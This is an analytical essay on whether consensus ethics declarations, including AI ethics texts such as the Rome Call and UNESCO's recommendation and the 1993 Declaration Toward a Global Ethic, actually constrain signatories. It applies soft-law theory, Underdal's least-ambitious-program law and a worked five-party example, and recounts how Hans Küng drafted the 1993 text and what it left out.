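# What Consensus Ethics Declarations Constrain in Practice

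## What these declarations are and what it would mean for one to bind

A consensus declaration is a statement of principles whose text every signatory had to accept. Governments, religious leaders and companies have agreed on such statements for decades, on subjects from human rights to forest management, and since about 2016 they have produced many on artificial intelligence. Courts can enforce hardly any of them. Whether signing changes how signatories behave is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how the drafters worded individual sentences.

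The fifth of six principles in the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched with Microsoft, IBM and others, is that "AI systems must be able to work reliably." A year later, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring and mass surveillance purposes", as IPS reported in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). Social scoring means rating citizens on their behaviour and rewarding or penalising them according to the rating. An outsider can recognise when a government is doing what the UNESCO recommendation rules out, but it is hard to think of anything a software company might do that would clearly breach the reliability principle.

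Yet the Rome Call uses the stronger verb, "must," while the UNESCO recommendation uses "should." The recommendation's clear wording also did not keep out unwilling countries. UNESCO's 193 members include some that, in IPS's words, "are known to use AI" for such surveillance. Strong verbs and named acts don't always occur together, and a text can have either without changing what anyone does.

### Who signs, and who would have to change

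*Towards a Global Ethic* (1993), an early interreligious declaration from the Parliament of the World's Religions, committed its signatories to norms that "should not be bonds and chains". They made promises about their own lives as well as addressing everyone else, so they were among the people who would have to change. This is rarely true of signatories to declarations on AI. In July 2024, leaders of eleven religions signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima with representatives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco present, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome in October 2025, which Christian Daily covered in *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. In June 2026, the World Council of Churches joined civil society groups in asking companies and states to stop using AI in military kill chains,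 the steps from finding a target to striking it, as Ecumenical News reported in *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*. These signatories can change how their own institutions use software, but otherwise their signatures put pressure on others. The Vatican announcement cited a figure of 85 percent of the world's population identifying with a religious tradition and concluded that the Rome Call represents most people on the planet. This argument concerns the Call's legitimacy and has no bearing on who builds the systems.

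Governments that sign joint statements have more power over the outcome. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration on AI, which Fortune (2026) described as nonbinding. Both the United States and China endorsed it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* has a later count of 91. Governments buy and use AI and can legislate on it, but companies build most of the leading models, and a minister's signature on a voluntary text places no duty on a company.

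Some joint statements come from mixed groups. Rome Call's *The call* lists its original signatories as the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian innovation ministry. Fortune (2020) described Facebook, Google and Amazon as "notably absent". Qualcomm signed in June 2025, according to the Rome Call website, and the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) announced Salesforce's signature that October. Other mixed coalitions have no large AI developer among their core members. Unions, faith bodies and campaign groups, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Coalitions of this kind can use blunt wording. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page that collects signatures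 from the public, rules out designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Only signatories who build such systems would have to give anything up.

Company principles are the type of declaration in which the signatory is also the party that would have to change. A company can publish its own principles without anyone else's agreement, so they are consensus declarations only in a loose sense, but the term fits exactly when rivals sign together. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.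 President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents on AI ethics and found a convergence on five principles: transparency (in 73 of them), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (avoiding harm; 60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that named the same principle still differed substantively on what it meant, why it mattered, to whom and to what it applied, and how to put it into practice.

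### Soft law and how to rate it

Soft law means written norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court can enforce as such. States often keep a text soft deliberately. The parties to the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, and the governments that agreed on forest principles in 1992 put "Non-Legally Binding" in the title. If a state disregards such a text, other states can complain and apply political pressure but cannot bring a legal claim. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments, firms and activists often prefer the softer forms, so a soft text is not necessarily a failed attempt at a harder one.

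*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides how soft a text is into three dimensions, which are matters of degree and can vary independently. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to someone else to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The table condenses the paper's proposed indicators for each dimension.

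| Dimension | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Unconditional duty, with signs that the parties meant to be legally bound | Duties with conditions or escape clauses; duties only to "endeavor" | Recommendations; explicit denial of any legal intent |
| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation | Broad areas of discretion | Impossible to determine whether conduct complies |
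| Delegation | Courts or agencies whose decisions bind | Nonbinding arbitration, mediation, monitoring with publicity | Bargaining among the parties; a forum for talks |

Almost every declaration on AI ethics would rate low on obligation if the term meant only legal obligation. A looser reading helps tell these texts apart: how far the wording says a party must act, as opposed to should, may or hopes to. As an example from the top of the scale, Abbott and colleagues cite the treaty rule that a diplomatic mission's archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be", which contains no conditions and leaves little room for dispute.

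The reliability principle rates low on all three counts. Its "must" applies to "AI systems" rather than to any signatory, and the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. It belongs at the very bottom of the scale for precision because it specifies no failure rate, test or type of use, so nobody could show that a given system fell short. The text names no one to interpret the principle or check compliance.

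UNESCO's sentence is also low on obligation, since it is a recommendation, worded with "should", that states apply voluntarily. It is low on delegation too, because no outside body can rule that a government has broken it. It differs in precision, where it falls in the middle of the scale. A citizen-scoring scheme is recognisable, but "mass surveillance" is more open to interpretation, because a government can always maintain that its cameras are aimed at particular suspects.

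Vagueness matters less when someone independent interprets the rule. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which is about as vague as many ethical principles, but courts have built increasingly precise precedent on it. Abbott and colleagues point out that such authorities are weak in most areas of international relations, where the actors an imprecise norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. Declarations on AI ethics are mostly in that position, so a company that has promised fairness generally decides for itself what fairness requires.

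### Complying with a text that changed nothing

None of these ratings measures how a text affects conduct. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left conduct out of their definition, because a scale that included compliance could not be used to test whether harder rules produce more of it. Here, compliance means conduct that matches the text, whatever caused it, and effect means the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done without signing.

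An example in the same article, credited there to the legal scholar Fred Schauer, shows the difference between compliance and effect. Suppose drivers on some road normally travel at 50 miles per hour. If the authorities post a precise limit of 55, every driver complies and nobody slows down. If they post a vague instruction to "drive slowly" instead, and drivers take that to mean ten miles per hour below normal, they slow to 40. Abbott and colleagues treat this as a caution but still expect vague rules to have less effect in most cases, since people tend to interpret them in their own favour. A rule can also have an effect without compliance, as when a 55 limit leads a driver who used to do 70 to slow to 60.

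The 55 sign lacks depth, which is how far a rule requires people to depart from what they would do anyway. If a rule has no depth, even full compliance has no effect, however many signatories there are.

IBM's signature on the Rome Call shows how hard this is to judge from outside. In a statement that FAO published for the Call's first anniversary, IBM's Darío Gil said the company was proud to have signed and described its centralised governance framework, risk assessment protocols and training programmes. These are consistent with the Rome Call, but Jobin and colleagues' 2019 list, compiled before the Call existed, already contains IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency and an IBM ethics guide for designers. At least some of IBM's work on AI ethics therefore came before the signature, and Gil's statement does not show how much of the rest the company would have done anyway.

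Selection bias is also a problem. Parties that already follow a declaration's principles have the least to change, so they are the most likely to sign. Comparing signatories with everyone else would therefore attribute to the declaration differences that existed before they signed. Better evidence comes from tracking the same parties before and after they sign and comparing them with similar parties that did not sign.

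### How an unenforceable text could still constrain

If a declaration does have an effect, it has to come about through something other than a court enforcing the declaration itself. The main candidates are these:

- Lawmakers may borrow the text later. Abbott and colleagues observe that nonbinding declarations can shape what states expect of one another until the expectation hardens into customary law or a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later turned concepts only sketched there into binding obligations, and a number of countries wrote the Declaration into their constitutions. The White House Accord contains what Basu calls a "vague reference" to future laws or regulations.
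- A promise can turn out to be a false statement. If a company tells customers or investors that it does something and it does not, a regulator or court may treat the gap as deception, under law that has nothing to do with AI ethics. This takes a sentence specific enough to be untrue. "Outside evaluators test our models" would qualify, and "AI systems must be able to work reliably" probably would not.
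- Signatories may care about their reputation. Abbott and colleagues count this among the reasons states comply with rules, and add that organisations which monitor conduct and publish the results create an implicit penalty for any state that wants to look trustworthy. Somebody has to be watching, and has to be able to recognise a breach.
- Staff and investors can quote the text back at management. They do not have to argue that the standard is right, because the company has already said so in public, and can go straight to whether a particular contract or product meets it.
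- A signatory may build procedures on the text, such as a review that every new product has to pass. When Salesforce signed the Rome Call, Renzo Pegoraro, the president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, spoke of "translating ethics into practice". Procedures can go on working after the people who signed have left. They are also the company's own, and unless an outsider has a say in them, management can rewrite them when they get in the way.

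## Why a text that everyone must accept tends to ask little

All of these mechanisms depend on a text that requires signatories to do something they are not already doing. Negotiating by consensus makes such a text less likely, because any party whose signature the organisers need can refuse to sign until a sentence it finds inconvenient is removed.

The political scientist Arild Underdal gave the standard account of the problem in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program" applies when all significant parties must agree to a joint measure and they judge it only on its own merits. Joint action will then be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party", as quoted by Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. The law also assumes that parties weigh the expected consequences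 of each option and care only about their own gains and losses. A party that prefers the present situation can refuse the proposal, but a party that wants a stronger text has no equivalent power, because blocking a weak text leaves it with none.

Judging a measure "on its own merits" rules out money, favours on other issues and political pressure. Underdal accepted that these sometimes get a reluctant party to agree, but thought that opponents of new joint action still had the advantage in international politics. In 1998 he narrowed the first condition, giving a veto only to "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force after the United States had repudiated it.

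A declaration can be issued without parties whose participation it needs to change behavior. The Rome Call went ahead without Facebook, Google and Amazon, but changing how the largest technology companies behaved would have required their support.

### Five parties and one standard

Suppose five parties, A to E, are negotiating a common standard with numbered levels, where higher numbers mean stricter rules. Each party has a current practice, the level it already meets, and a ceiling, the strictest level it would sign. The text is set at the lowest ceiling among the parties that have to sign. Its effect on a signatory is the number of levels that party must rise to meet it, or zero if the party already meets or exceeds it.

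If *p* is a party's practice, *c* its ceiling and *L* the level of the text, then *L* is the smallest *c* among the signatories, and the total effect is the sum of max(0, *L* − *p*) over all signatories.

| Party | Current practice | Ceiling | Climb if all sign (text at 2) | Climb without A (text at 5) | Climb without A and B (text at 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | – |
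| C | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | | | 0 | 7 | 6 |

When all five must sign, A's ceiling limits the text to 2. Everyone already practises at least 2, so compliance is perfect and nobody's conduct changes. If the other four go ahead without A, the lowest remaining ceiling is B's, and the text rises to 5. The total effect is then 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 7.

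Leaving out B as well raises the text to 6 but lowers the total to 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, because the extra level that C and D each climb does not make up for the three levels lost with B. D and E on their own could agree on 7, for a total of 5, and E alone could commit to 9, for a total of 3. As the group shrinks from four members to one, the average climb per signatory rises from 1.75 to 2, 2.5 and then 3, while the total falls. Smaller groups can agree on more depth, but at some point the added depth no longer compensates for the missing members. In this example the total is highest with four signatories, but with other numbers it could be highest with two or all five.

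Compliance is complete in every version, so a compliance rate could not tell the text that changed nothing from the one that changed most.

The arithmetic assumes that signatories do what they have signed, outsiders carry on as before, and E does not treat the agreed minimum as permission to relax. (If E slipped from 6 to 5 under the four-party text, the total would be 6 instead of 7.) It also counts every party's levels equally. If A owned half the world's fishing boats, one level of movement from A could be worth more than everything the others agreed. Ceilings may also depend on who else signs. B might accept 5 only if its competitor A does too, and then leaving A out would weaken the text as well as reduce the membership.

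### Whether high compliance is good news

By the early 1990s a number of scholars had concluded that states generally keep their international agreements, with little or no enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996) called these scholars the "managerial" school. They broadly accepted the school's finding but disputed what it proved.

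They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they agree to, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore reflect easy promises rather than a willingness to keep hard ones.

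A model of two countries negotiating tariff cuts shows why deeper agreements might come with stronger enforcement. Both start with tariffs of 100 percent and gain from mutual cuts, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring it requires longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the need for longer retaliation follows from the growing temptation to cheat.

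Downs and colleagues then look for real agreements that were deep but unenforced, and find few. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms treaty, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Mediterranean Plan on marine pollution won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) credited to the 1987 Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it.

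The hardest case for Downs and colleagues is START, which reduced nuclear warheads by about 40 percent without enforcement provisions. They doubt that the treaty required as much change as this suggests, because the baseline came from the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. Their doubt is reasonable in this case, but it also shows how hard their thesis is to refute. Large changes in conduct often coincide with large political changes, so a sceptic can always attribute them to the politics rather than the treaty.

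Chayes and Chayes (1993) had made the managerial case three years earlier in *On Compliance*, and they anticipated parts of the objection. They thought nobody could verify the general level of compliance, and they treated a "propensity to comply" as a working assumption, adopted because it is useful. They also knew that compliance can be worthless. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

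Chayes and Chayes disagree with Downs and colleagues about what happens to the limit on what a party will accept. They describe treaty-making as a process in which governments "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests" over years of argument, first between ministries and then between states. A loose first agreement, which critics dismiss as a lowest common denominator, may be the start of serious attention to a problem. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy, and punishment does little to fix any of these.

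The ozone treaty gives this side some support. The protocol its parties signed in 1987 may have changed little at first, but in 1990 they agreed in London to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. Trade supports the other side, because when governments agreed on much deeper trade rules in the Uruguay Round, they also made them easier to enforce. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, whereas in the World Trade Organization (WTO) only a unanimous decision can stop one.

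Chayes and Chayes's optimism about treaty compliance mostly does not apply to a declaration that its signatories agree once and never revisit. Their managerial argument relies on the legal duty to obey treaties, on officials who treat a treaty as a rule to follow, and often on bodies that interpret and update the text. A voluntary declaration creates no legal duty and often has no such body, so the only support for compliance is whatever routine the signatories build for themselves.

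### Ways round the least willing party

Organisers who want more than the minimum can change the reluctant party's incentives, its duties or its place in the group. In the example, paying A enough to accept level 5 would keep all five signatories and raise the total effect to 10, because A would rise three levels along with the others. Hovi and Sprinz describe a subtler version from the European Union in the 1980s, when Britain was the least ambitious government in negotiations over pollution from large combustion plants. Other members compensated Britain's former allies, which left Britain isolated. It eventually made concessions, although the unanimity rule still gave it a veto. Organisers of a voluntary declaration seldom have much money to offer, but they can offer publicity.

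In theory, setting different duties for different parties would do even better. If each of the five committed to its own ceiling, the climbs would be 0, 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 13, the highest of any arrangement. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. But nobody can observe a party's ceiling directly, so its duties would depend on how much it says it can bear, which gives it a reason to understate that amount.

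Opt-outs let a reluctant party sign without taking on the disputed duty. Some treaties allow a special majority to make technical rules that apply to everyone, often with a right to opt out. The international civil aviation body can make safety rules this way. If A signed the level-5 text but opted out of the standard, the text would have five signatures but its total effect would still be 7, so anyone who judged it by its signatories would overrate it.

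Organisers can also leave the reluctant party out. Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will rarely need to defect, reasoning that those states can then set and enforce a higher standard. This may explain why many of the deepest agreements have few members. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a broad community. The AI summits have moved towards wider membership.

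The decision procedure also matters. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 percent of the formal decision rules and 79 percent of those used in practice. Under majority voting, the least ambitious member may be outvoted. European negotiations over catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity, and an ambitious standard became possible after the rule changed. But a majority cannot sign a declaration on anyone else's behalf, so this remedy is available only to organisations that adopt texts by vote.

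Unanimity can even protect a strict rule that already exists. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could also block their removal. Consensus declarations get less of this protection because people can stop citing an old declaration, or sign a weaker one later, without anyone's permission.

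The order of proposals can matter too. Suppose two governments each have a veto, and both prefer either of two reforms to no reform. If the demanding reform comes up first, the less ambitious government will veto it and wait for the modest one, which the other government will then accept. If the modest reform comes up first, the more ambitious government can veto it and wait for the demanding one, which then passes. A chair who controls which draft is considered last therefore has some influence over how demanding the final text is.

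### Wording that each side reads differently

Parties that want different things can still agree on wording when none of them will pay, leave or give way. Chayes and Chayes observe that negotiators often sweep an issue they cannot resolve "under the rug with a formula that can mean what each party wants".

They do not think this is necessarily dishonest. The parties may be unable to agree on anything more precise, and a general standard can outlast detailed rules if the people applying it deserve some trust. The North Atlantic Treaty commits its members to develop their capacity to resist armed attack by "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", without specifying how many soldiers or how much money, and it has proved remarkably durable. Precision also has drawbacks, as in tax codes, where detailed drafting creates loopholes.

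In the five-party example, an ambiguous text has no single level. Its total effect would be 13, as with separate duties, if every party read it at its own ceiling, and zero if every party read it as describing what it already did. Because the wording permits both outcomes, something outside the text has to determine the effect, such as a court, a critical public or a signatory's own lawyers.

The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABM) restricted tests of missile-defence "components", and lawyers settled what that term covered. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a space-based defence, and Congress insisted that testing stay within the treaty's traditional interpretation. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against intricate internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously and usually cleared a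 test because limited power or some other design feature meant that the device could not work as a component. The treaty therefore did shape the programme, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests justified in the same way.

A party may also sign clear wording that it does not intend to follow. Chayes and Chayes mention governments that join human rights agreements to appease critics at home or abroad. Underdal's law does not cover this case, because it assumes that parties refuse terms whose consequences they dislike, and a party that expects no consequences has no reason to refuse. This could explain why governments known to use AI for mass surveillance accepted the sentence against it in UNESCO's text. The least willing party limits what a group will do, but the group may agree to a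 text that goes considerably further.

### Agreeing without agreeing why

Several philosophers and legal scholars have defended agreements that leave the deepest disputes unsettled. Such agreements are thin, meaning that the parties share few of the reasons behind them, but they need not require little. People with irreconcilable views on why torture is wrong can still ban it, and a government that tortures prisoners would have to change a great deal to comply. Setting aside the reasons helps when they were the obstacle to agreement, but it doesn't help with party A, which objects to the required conduct itself.

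Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, made the best-known case for thin agreement while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He described a UNESCO meeting at which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they did agree, provided nobody asked them why. Maritain took this to show that people with incompatible premises can agree on practical conclusions.

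UNESCO had tried to find out how far such agreement went. In The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale writes that the agency sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to intellectuals, political leaders, institutions and others in the spring of 1947 and received about sixty replies. Most members of the UN commission responsible for the Declaration apparently did not know about the survey. When the commission received UNESCO's report that December, it voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against circulating it to member states or using it in the drafting.

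Decades later, scholars cited the survey as proof that every culture shares the principles behind human rights. Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, finds this implausible. UNESCO's 1949 volume contained 30 responses, and the archives held another 22, along with letters from people who refused to take part. One of those who refused, the civil liberties lawyer Morris Ernst, thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over.

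Maritain's anecdote shows that people who argue about rights can reach agreement, but it is weak evidence about constraint because those people were not the governments that would have to respect the rights. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Assembly decides by vote, so the least willing states could abstain instead of accepting the text.

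The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. People who disagree about a great deal can adopt a constitution because they agree on the abstractions, and can live under it because they agree on particulars. For example, two judges with opposed theories of free speech can both conclude that a newspaper may print a certain article.

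Agreement on a particular case constrains what people do, since the judges' ruling decides what happens to the newspaper. Agreement on an abstract principle does so only after someone with authority has applied it to cases, and most AI declarations appoint nobody to do that. Their signatories could instead agree not to do a specific thing, which they can do without sharing a theory.

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked what would make an agreement last. In an "overlapping consensus", people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it advantageous. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on those terms, and either faith would have stopped if it had become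 dominant. A declaration raises the similar question of whether a signatory would stand by the text after its interests changed. Readers cannot tell from the signature, because both kinds of signatory sign the same text. Rawls was also writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, where legislatures and courts already apply the shared principles. The consensus explains why people keep supporting those institutions, and without them it would have much less to stabilize.

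Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with television pictures of demonstrators in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer, an American political theorist, recognised at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, and a law that treated party members like everyone else. Viewers on another continent could support the demonstrators without sharing their full, "thick" idea of a good society. For Walzer, the thin morality that people share across cultures consists largely of prohibitions, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny, and people can hold it intensely.

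This is the most encouraging of the four accounts for anyone drafting a declaration, because prohibitions are the part of morality that a short text can state precisely. But it only explains how strangers understand one another. The demonstrators' demands had force because huge crowds were making them. Their government did not object to the word on the signs, since Czechoslovakia's state motto was "Truth prevails".

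## What was left out of the 1993 Declaration Toward a Global Ethic

Hans Küng, the Swiss Catholic theologian who drafted the 1993 declaration for the Parliament of the World's Religions, later used Walzer's terms to explain that he had been trying to write a thin ethic, one that people of every religion and of none could accept. Che Nordin (2015), in *Sorotan dan Kritikan Awal Terhadap Deklarasi ke Arah Suatu Etika Global*, traces the borrowing to a book Küng published in 1998. Several of the people involved have described what they kept out of the text and why.

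### How Küng came to write it

In March 1989, Küng lectured at the University of Chicago, where local groups were planning to mark the centenary of the 1893 World's Parliament of Religions. He urged them to proclaim an ethical consensus among the religions. Küng (1994) recalls in *Historia, sentido y método de la Declaración en pro de una ética* that the organisers soon invited him to help draft one, but the necessary meetings never took place.

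Leonard Swidler, a professor of religion at Temple University, then wrote a public appeal for a declaration. He wanted the religions' own forums to propose revisions, and hoped that every religion and ethical community would eventually accept the result as a counterpart to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Küng had seen many such appeals and expected little from them, but after some corrections he became the first to sign this one.

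The Parliament's executive director, Daniel Gómez-Ibáñez, went to Tübingen, Germany, in February 1992 to ask Küng for a text. The organisers imagined two or three pages on "global values". Küng thought a text that short could only be a nonbinding announcement, so he agreed instead to write a longer, reasoned declaration of a "global ethic".

Hans Küng, who drafted the declaration, spent the summer term running a colloquium with scholars from several religions, but could not decide how to arrange the material. He found the classical virtues dull. His students wanted a text organised by problem, which he thought would be too difficult because he would have to work through sexual morality, the family, business, the media and the state. On 2 July, while talking with colleagues after a session, he realised that he could build the main part on four ancient maxims against killing, stealing, lying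 and sexual wrongdoing. This decision also affected the content, because a declaration organised by problem would have needed a position on each problem, while the maxims allowed him to leave out points on which there was no agreement.

Küng finished a full draft on 14 July 1992 and a second in October, which Swidler translated into English. The Parliament's organizers in Chicago took almost eight months to reply, while trustees, bishops, scholars and monks studied the text. Küng sent back the final version on 17 July 1993, six weeks before the Parliament opened. By his count, more than a hundred people from all the major religions had taken part in the consultation, but Gómez-Ibáñez puts the number above 200 in *The Global Ethic*. Küng, who disliked the compromise prose that committees produce, writes that the participants' suggestions improved many details but never changed the basic structure.

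The delay ended a plan to have internationally known religious figures examine and adopt the text in advance. The organisers had first agreed to give the text to every member of the Parliament, but only about 200 delegates received it, followed by the press.

### Binding values that nobody would reject

Küng set himself rules for the declaration, which Che Nordin collects from Küng's books. It should not repeat the Universal Declaration, take sides in politics, rule on difficult individual cases, argue philosophy or proclaim a religion. It should be plain enough for newspaper readers, critical of the religions themselves, and acceptable to atheists while keeping a religious basis. Two further rules largely determined the content. The text had to reach the level of binding values and irrevocable standards, and it had to avoid statements that conflicted with any existing religious or ethical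 tradition.

It is hard to declare values that bind people whether or not they agree to them while also requiring every delegate's agreement. One delegate's objection is no reason to leave out a value that binds people regardless. If an objection is enough to remove a value, the finished list shows what the delegates were willing to accept in 1993, and they could change their minds.

Küng answered that the drafting created no new norms. The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) confirms that "there is already a consensus among the religions" and describes its truth as "already known, but yet to be lived in heart and action". On this view, the values get their authority from the religions, and the drafter only looks for the overlap. This may explain why everything in the overlap is binding, but it does not explain why a statement of what binds everyone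 should omit a norm that one tradition considers just as irrevocable, such as the Catholic prohibition of abortion.

The words "yet to be lived" also affect whether the text could constrain anyone. A religious leader gives up nothing by agreeing that the religions teach honesty and peace. Living by those teachings would have required some leaders to change a great deal, as the signatories admit when they write of religious leaders who "incite aggression, fanaticism, hate and xenophobia". Leaders could still accept the declaration easily, probably because nobody was going to check whether they lived up to it.

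### What the directives ask for

The "fundamental demand" of the declaration is that "every human being must be treated humanely". Küng combines it with the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would wish others to treat them, and derives four "irrevocable directives":

- "You shall not kill", which he develops into a commitment to non-violence and respect for life.
- "You shall not steal", which becomes a commitment to solidarity and a just economic order.
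- "You shall not lie", which becomes a commitment to tolerance and truthfulness.
- "You shall not commit sexual immorality", which becomes a commitment to equal rights and partnership between men and women.

The directive against killing imposes a strong obligation, though not a legal one. It says "no one has the right" to torture, injure or kill another human being, and Küng attaches no conditions. Torture is fairly easy to recognise, but the ban on killing is less precise. The next paragraph says that an international order of peace needs "protection and defense against perpetrators of violence", so a pacifist and an army chaplain could both sign. The directive does not mention capital punishment. It gives "all people" a right to life without defining when someone becomes a person, which is often the central question in the abortion debate.

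The directive on sexual immorality is just as forceful, but its opening command is much less precise. The text that the Parliament of the World's Religions publishes does not define sexual immorality, so each religion can supply its own definition. People can affirm the same words whether they consider contraception a sin or a duty. Later, however, the signatories accept a more precise duty to resist anyone who preaches "the domination of one sex over the other", even on religious grounds. This might have caused difficulties for some of them. Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, the Catholic archbishop of Chicago, signed the declaration although his Church ordains only men. He could reply that an all-male priesthood is not domination, and nobody outside the Church had the authority to overrule him.

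Both directives rank lowest on delegation, since the declaration appoints no one to interpret them or settle disputes. Küng does mention penalties in the directive on lying, which says that politicians who deceive their people "deserve to lose their offices and their voters" and that religious representatives who stir up hatred deserve to lose their followers. But voters and believers could already withdraw their support, and the declaration gives them no new way to establish that someone has broken it.

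The declaration comes closest to a personal promise in its introduction, where the signatories pledge that they "shall not oppress, injure, torture, or kill other human beings". Taken literally, this is a pacifist vow and goes further than Küng's section on violence. Küng did not write the introduction, which Gómez-Ibáñez and Thomas Baima, a Catholic priest on the Parliament's board, produced as a short summary for publicity.

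### What the drafters kept out

God is the best-known omission. The Los Angeles Times' *Meeting of World Religions Leads to Ethics Rules* explained that naming God would have excluded Buddhists, who do not believe in a divine being. The declaration instead refers once to "an Ultimate Reality". Zovkić, in *Međureligijski dokument o globalnoj etici predložen u Chicagu 1993*, thinks that Jews, Christians and Muslims could reasonably complain about such an impersonal name. Gómez-Ibáñez adds that Küng quoted no sacred texts, to avoid favouring one religion over another.

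Leaving out God removed a reason for the declaration's rules but kept the rules, as philosophers who defend thin agreement recommend. Other omissions left the declaration with no rules on some subjects. Küng writes that including abortion or euthanasia would have torpedoed it from the start. Gómez-Ibáñez's list of missing subjects also includes genetic manipulation and organ transplants. He says all of them were left out because, in 1993, nobody had identified any agreement to express.

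Dennis McCann, a religious studies professor who helped organise the Parliament, reports in a footnote that early attempts at more specific wording revealed no consensus beyond the basic directives. According to McCann, *Toward a Global Ethic* left the role of women, marriage, divorce, birth control and abortion unresolved. The Los Angeles Times reported that it also omitted population growth. Religious teaching on many of these subjects directly affects what people do, including whether they divorce or use contraception. The drafters could include the general principle of partnership between the sexes only by leaving such questions to each religion.

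Küng also ruled out positions on political disputes, citing the conflict in the Middle East and the solution to the international debt crisis as examples. The declaration does mention the debt crisis, but only to call for "a solution which can be supported by all sides", without specifying who should pay. Küng was bolder about weapons, calling disarmament "the commandment of the times", but he did not name a country or a weapon.

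In the closing part, the signatories concede that universal consensus on many disputed questions "will be difficult to attain". They ask doctors, scientists, journalists and other professions to write codes of ethics with specific guidelines, and urge each religion to formulate its own "very specific ethics". Each profession and religion can therefore set precise rules without the others' agreement.

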